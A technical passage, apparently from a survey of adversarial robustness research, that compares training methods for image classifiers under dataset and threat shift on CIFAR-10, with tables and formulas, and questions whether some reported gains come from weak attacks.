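Extra data, newer architectures and larger networks mostly move a model along the trend lines. A few models with an unusual loss function or design score far above a trend line, but only under threat shift, where the images stay the same and the attack changes.

For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the results that Li and colleagues report imply this line for the threat-shift score:

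y = 0.468x + 4.78

Here x is in-distribution (ID) robust accuracy in percent, and a model's adversarial effective robustness (AER) is its distance above the line. Of the 20 published models in the main results, 18 lie within about three points of the line. The other two are a hypersphere embedding (HE) model, 16.2 points above the line, and an adaptive smoothing (AS) model, 9.4 points above it. Li and colleagues also single out max-margin training (MMA) and variation regularisation (VR). The table lists each method beneath the PGD model they compared it with.

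| Training | ID clean accuracy (%) | ID robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, dataset shift (%) | AER, dataset shift | Robust accuracy, threat shift (%) | AER, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.5 | 52.4 | 31.6 | −0.61 | 26.5 | −2.84 |
| VR | 72.7 | 49.9 | 31.8 | +1.47 | 34.7 | +6.55 |
| PGD | 85.3 | 53.5 | 32.1 | −0.88 | 27.9 | −1.94 |
| HE | 85.1 | 53.8 | 32.4 | −0.72 | 46.2 | +16.22 |
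| PGD | 80.4 | 39.0 | 22.2 | −0.39 | 21.8 | −1.27 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 41.9 | 24.7 | +0.02 | 35.1 | +10.74 |
| PGD | 91.1 | 66.0 | 42.6 | +0.71 | 34.0 | −1.67 |
| AS | 95.2 | 69.5 | 43.3 | −1.03 | 46.7 | +9.41 |

### Variation regularisation

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when a model trained against one set of changes, S, will also resist a larger set, T. They split a network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g, and define the variation of h as:

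V(h, N) = E₍x₎ [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

N(x) is the set of altered versions of picture x that an attacker may produce. Variation is therefore the largest distance between the features of two such versions, averaged over pictures. If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models, then:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The constant σ limits how fast the output of g can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. Because S lies inside T, the worst picture in S and the worst picture in T both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the variation. g magnifies this difference by a factor of at most σ, and the loss magnifies the result by a factor of at most ρ. With σ = 2, ρ = 1 and a variation of 0.3, the stronger attacker can raise the average loss by at most 0.6 more than the weaker one can.

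A developer doesn't know T, so VR adds a multiple of V(h, S) to the training loss instead. This helps in theory only if low variation under the training attack implies low variation under the new one. Dai and colleagues express that condition as an expansion function, which limits variation under the new attack in terms of variation under the training attack. For some pairs of attacks, the limit could be too loose to guarantee anything. Variation also depends on feature scale. Halving every feature and doubling the weights of g halves V without changing any predictions, so the bound also needs σ.

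The fairest test of VR in OODRobustBench compares two ResNet-18 networks. VR raises robust accuracy from 27.9% to 31.0% under threat shift and from 30.2% to 31.4% under dataset shift, while in-distribution robust accuracy falls from 49.4% to 48.9%. The small gain under dataset shift surprised Li and colleagues because VR was not designed to provide it. VR also lowers clean accuracy from 83.4% to 72.9%.

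The gain under threat shift comes entirely from the four attacks outside the ℓp family. Average robust accuracy against the two ℓp attacks falls from 45.5% to 43.3%. The theory suggests that accuracy would not fall against at least one of these, the larger ℓ∞ attack, because it is the clearest case of a new attacker who can do everything the training attacker could and more. It is unclear from the average which of the two scores fell.

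### Hypersphere embedding

The last layer of a network gives each class l a score, W_l · z, where z is the list of features for a picture and W_l the list of weights for the class. This score equals ‖W_l‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_l, where θ_l is the angle between the two lists. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, rescale both lists to length 1, so that only the angle matters. During training they also subtract a margin m from the correct class's score and multiply all scores by a constant s:

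loss = −log [ e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ over l ≠ y of e^(s · cos θ_l) ) ]

They use s = 15 and m = 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Suppose there are two classes, and a picture has a cosine of 0.5 for the correct class and 0.4 for the other. Without the margin, the correct class gets a probability of 82% and the loss is 0.20. With the margin, the probability falls to 18% and the loss rises to 1.70, so training keeps widening the gap even though the prediction is already correct.

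Pang and colleagues argue that this also makes the training attack more efficient. Changing the length of z cannot change the predicted class (if the last layer has no constant terms), so any part of an attack step that changes only the length is wasted. In their test on a network with standard training, two PGD steps reduced accuracy to 50.4% with the usual loss, and to 33.8% when they normalised the features in the attack's loss.

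In OODRobustBench, the HE model has 53.8% ID robust accuracy. The line predicts 30.0% under threat shift for a model with that accuracy, but the HE model scores 46.2%. Under dataset shift it scores 32.4%, slightly below the line and almost the same as its PGD baseline, which has the same wide ResNet architecture. Pang and colleagues report a similarly small difference in clean accuracy on corrupted images for another pair of networks, with 77.3% with HE and 77.2% without it.

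HE ranks 70th among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models by ID robust accuracy but third by overall score, which averages its scores under dataset shift and threat shift. The whole rise comes from its threat-shift score. If that score had been the predicted 30.0%, HE's overall score would be 31.2% instead of 39.3%, and it would rank between 59th and 89th.

### Max-margin training and adaptive smoothing

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same bound for every picture. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use a different one for each. A picture's margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it:

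d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the model's prediction for x + δ is not y

MMA finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify a picture and minimises the loss there, which pushes the boundary between classes away from the picture. The size of this change, called the margin, differs between pictures, so MMA trains on each picture at its own distance. If one picture has a margin of 3/255 and another a margin of 15/255, a training attack with a fixed bound of 8/255 goes far past the boundary for the first and never reaches it for the second.

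The ℓ∞ model trained with MMA is 13 points more robust under threat shift than its PGD baseline, but its ID robust accuracy is 41.9%, 12 points below HE's. The gain doesn't appear in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 model trained with MMA scores 16.5% under threat shift, the lowest of the 19 published ℓ2 models that Li and colleagues list. Two other models with similar ID robust accuracy score 18.3% and 18.6%. The new attacks are harder relative to the training attack for ℓ2 models, which leaves less room for a gain, but one would still expect to see some.

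Adaptive smoothing, by Bai and colleagues, is a way of combining two finished networks. One has high clean accuracy and little robustness, and the other is adversarially trained. The combined class probabilities are:

p(x) = (1 − α(x)) · p_standard(x) + α(x) · p_robust(x)

Another network chooses the robust network's weight α for each picture, ideally close to 1 when the picture looks attacked. Suppose that in a two-class task, the standard network gives an attacked picture of a cat a 99% probability of being a dog, while the robust network gives it a 60% probability of being a cat. With α = 0.9, the combined probability of "cat" is 54% and the answer is right, but with α = 0.5 it is only 31%.

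Li and colleagues say that AS also improves ID robust accuracy, but they compare it with a PGD baseline that is weaker than the best available. The most robust single network in the collection has the same architecture as the robust part of the AS model. Compared with that network, AS is just over a point less robust on the original images and under dataset shift, but 11 points more robust under threat shift (46.7% against 35.8%). Its clean accuracy is also two points higher.

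### Could weak attacks explain the gains?

Li and colleagues checked MM5 against AutoAttack, but for ReColor, StAdv, PPGD and LPA they used settings that earlier studies had found effective. These four attacks make up two thirds of the threat-shift score, on which HE beats its baseline by 18.3 points. If the two models do equally well against the two ℓp attacks, as they do on the ID test, HE must lead by an average of 27 points on the other four.

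Pang and colleagues attacked one network trained with PGD and one trained with PGD and HE. The size of HE's advantage depended heavily on the attack, which is a reason for suspicion. The adapted attack in the table uses HE's training loss, including s and m. The PGD network has no such loss, so the table gives its result under the ordinary attack instead.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | PGD training (%) | PGD training with HE (%) | Difference |
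|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 54.0 | 59.4 | +5.4 |
| PGD, 20 steps, adapted to HE | 54.0 | 55.3 | +1.3 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.6 | 57.6 | +6.0 |
| PGD, 500 steps, adapted to HE | 51.6 | 52.5 | +0.9 |
| FAB | 51.2 | 54.5 | +3.2 |
| Feature attack | 52.4 | 52.9 | +0.5 |
| SPSA (estimates gradients), 80 steps | 65.7 | 66.0 | +0.3 |

Adapting the attack removes most of the advantage. A likely cause is the narrow range of HE's scores. PGD's gradient is a sum over the wrong classes, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If an image has cosines of 0.5 for the correct class, 0.4 for one rival and 0 for the eight others, then without the factor s the rival gets only 16% of the weight, and the attack pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes at once. With s = 15, the rival gets 98%, so the attack pushes the image almost entirely towards that class.

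The separate effects of HE's parts fit this account. Under ordinary 20-step PGD, robust accuracy is 54.0% without HE, 54.5% when only the features are normalised and 53.9% when only the weights are. When both are normalised, the scores become plain cosines and robust accuracy rises to 59.0%. Combining the two could also have a real benefit, so the rise doesn't establish that the account is correct.

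HE's ID robust accuracy is reliable. AutoAttack gives 53.7% for the larger network that Pang and colleagues trained, and MM5 gives 53.8% for the HE model in OODRobustBench. The 46.2% under new attacks remains in doubt. LPA, for instance, maximises the model's loss minus a penalty for exceeding the similarity limit. If HE's scores can only vary between −1 and 1, the penalty may outweigh the loss, and the attack may then stop before reaching changes that would succeed.

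The other two methods show smaller warning signs. An MMA model was one of the two for which MM5 overstated robustness. In AS, the standard network should add little robustness of its own, yet the combination resists new attacks 11 points better than the best single robust network. The two networks may make different mistakes, which would be a real advantage, or the network that sets α may make the gradient hard to follow.

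A tester could separate these explanations by including s in the loss when attacking HE, running each attack for more steps, and trying an attack that needs no gradients. A tester could also test the HE model on adversarial examples made against the PGD baseline. If HE misclassified these more often than examples made directly against it, the direct attack would be too weak. Until such tests confirm them, the gains of HE, MMA and AS under threat shift justify further testing but are not a sound basis for choosing a defence.

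### Training on other attacks

A developer can also train on a different attack, or on several, instead of changing the loss. The next table gives results for these methods on CIFAR-10, with the corruption defences CARD-Deck and PLAT at the end for comparison. The "ID" and dataset-shift columns use the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 for every model, including those not trained on it.

| Training | Network | ID clean accuracy (%) | ID robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) | Robust accuracy, dataset shift (%) | Four non-ℓp attacks (%) | Two ℓp attacks (%) | All six (%) |
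|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 83.4 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 19.1 | 45.5 | 27.9 |
| ACL | ResNet-18 | 82.3 | 49.4 | 30.1 | 20.2 | 45.1 | 28.5 |
| MSD with REx | ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 43.3 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| ReColor | ResNet-50 | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 17.0 |
| StAdv | ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | ResNet-50 | 71.6 | 28.6 | 16.8 | 48.4 | 33.1 | 43.3 |
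| PAT, own features | ResNet-50 | 82.4 | 30.4 | 16.8 | 32.1 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| PAT with VR | ResNet-50 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 55.0 | 33.6 | 47.8 |
| Several attacks, average loss | ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 39.9 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 30.5 |
| Several attacks, largest loss | ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 25.6 | 13.1 | 30.2 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Several attacks, random choice | ResNet-50 | 85.2 | 22.1 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 31.0 | 18.8 |
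| GAT-fs | ResNet-50 | 82.1 | 41.9 | 24.8 | 17.2 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| CARD-Deck | WRN-18-2 | 96.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PLAT | ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

#### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, to limit how much the training attack can change an image. The PPGD and LPA attacks are limited by the same measure. One version of PAT computes LPIPS with features from AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the other uses features from the model being trained.

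PAT with VR averages 47.8% on the six attacks, 20 points more than PGD training. Much of this lead arises because PPGD and LPA resemble the attacks used to train PAT. Dai and colleagues also point out that the LPIPS attack is stronger than the other attacks in the original tests of PAT and covers much of what they can do. A model trained on the LPIPS attack can therefore resist the others more easily than a model trained on the others can resist the LPIPS attack.

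PAT with VR is less robust than PGD training to ℓp attacks, despite using a larger network. Its robust accuracy is 29.4% against the standard ℓ∞ attack, 20 points lower than PGD training, and 17.4% under dataset shift, 13 points lower. A developer who cannot rule out either ℓp or non-ℓp attacks has no good option in the table, because PGD training has only 19.1% robust accuracy against the non-ℓp attacks.

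#### Several attacks at once

Multi-attack training uses four attacks, ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor. Its three versions minimise different losses at each step: the average over the four attacks, the largest of the four, or the loss for one attack picked at random. If the losses are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.2, the first version trains on all four attacks and the second only on the one with a loss of 2.2, so the second should make the model's robustness more even across the attacks.

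The model trained on the largest loss scores about 30% on both groups of attacks, but its ID robust accuracy is only 25.6%, compared with 39.9% for the average loss. Both versions reach about 30% over the six attacks, only two or three points above PGD training, even though they were trained on StAdv and ReColor. Picking an attack at random during training gives much worse results.

GAT-fs trains on composite attacks, which combine changes such as a colour shift and an ℓ∞ perturbation in one image. It has 41.9% ID robust accuracy but averages 18.3% on the two ℓp attacks. With PGD training, accuracy falls far less between the same two tests, from 49.4% to 45.5%.

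None of these methods brings a useful gain under dataset shift. ReColor training has the highest AER there, 2.6 points, but its robust accuracy is only 3.4%. The trend line reaches zero at an ID robust accuracy of about 7%, so a weak model can lie above the line even if it is barely robust.

#### Self-supervision and methods for shifted data

Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) first trains a network without labels to give similar features to different views of the same picture, including attacked views. Models trained without labels sometimes perform better on shifted data. Li and colleagues call the benefit marginal for ACL, but its robust accuracy under dataset shift is 30.1%, slightly below the 30.2% for PGD training with labels.

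CARD-Deck and PLAT, which have almost no in-distribution robust accuracy, do no better under dataset shift and score zero on all six new attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that methods designed for shifted data need adversarial training as well.

MSD with REx is an attempt at such a combination. At every step of the training attack, MSD (multi steepest descent) tries one move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. REx (risk extrapolation) penalises differences in loss between domains, such as photographs and drawings. Here each attack counts as a domain:

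loss = Σ over k of L_k + β · Var(L₁, …, L_K)

L_k is the loss under attack k, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The method does worse than PGD training on every measure of robustness in the table. Under dataset shift it loses 4.0 points, and the trend line predicts a 4.4-point drop based on its lower ID robust accuracy alone. The penalty evens out losses between attacks but doesn't train the network to treat a foggy picture like a clear one. Li and colleagues suggest using groups of data as the domains instead.

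### Averaging specialised networks

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train a separate copy of a network for each goal and average the copies' weights. One copy sees clean images, one sees ℓ∞ attacks and one sees ℓ2 attacks. After every training step, the method updates a shared set of weights θ_g:

θ_g ← 0.999 · θ_g + 0.001 · (γ₁θ₁ + γ₂θ₂ + γ₃θ₃)

The mixing weights γ sum to 1. The copies train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, each copy restarts from θ_g every five epochs, which keeps the copies close enough to average. The final model is θ_g, so it is no larger than an ordinary network, although training takes two or three copies.

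The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for a wide ResNet, WRN-32-10. AutoAttack measured robust accuracy, and the last column has no attacker.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ at 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 at 0.5 (%) | Clean accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 87.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| MSD | 86.3 | 46.7 | 67.1 | 48.8 |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 91.0 | 52.9 | 59.0 | 79.3 |
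| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 88.1 | 53.3 | 68.1 | 78.2 |
| Generalist, all three | 89.7 | 50.6 | 63.4 | 79.6 |

Only the version with clean and ℓ∞ copies is trained without ℓ2 attacks, so the ℓ2 test measures its robustness to a new norm. It gains 5.0 points over PGD training in that test, less than its 6.8-point gain against the ℓ∞ attack.

Part of both gains may come from a weak baseline. In OODRobustBench, a slightly deeper wide ResNet with PGD training has 52.4% in-distribution robust accuracy, six points more than the PGD network here and about the same as Generalist. Its clean accuracy is 86.5%, so Generalist's advantage in clean accuracy looks more secure. On ImageNet, the gains over PGD training are small. For a ResNet-50 with all three copies, robust accuracy rises from 35.0% to 35.9% in the ℓ∞ norm and from 57.3% to 58.9% in the ℓ2 norm.

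Wang and colleagues also report a "union" score, which they define as the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results. The term usually means the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. The version trained on both norms scores 60.7% by their definition, but it could score at most 53.3% by the usual one, because it classifies only 53.3% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.

The version with all three copies is almost five points more accurate than PGD training on corrupted images and 2.4 points more accurate on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues give these figures for the highest severity, but their 74.8% for PGD training on corrupted images is close to the 77.2% that Pang and colleagues found for a similar network over all five severities. One would expect a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues also attack only ordinary images, so their tests do not measure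 robust accuracy under dataset shift.
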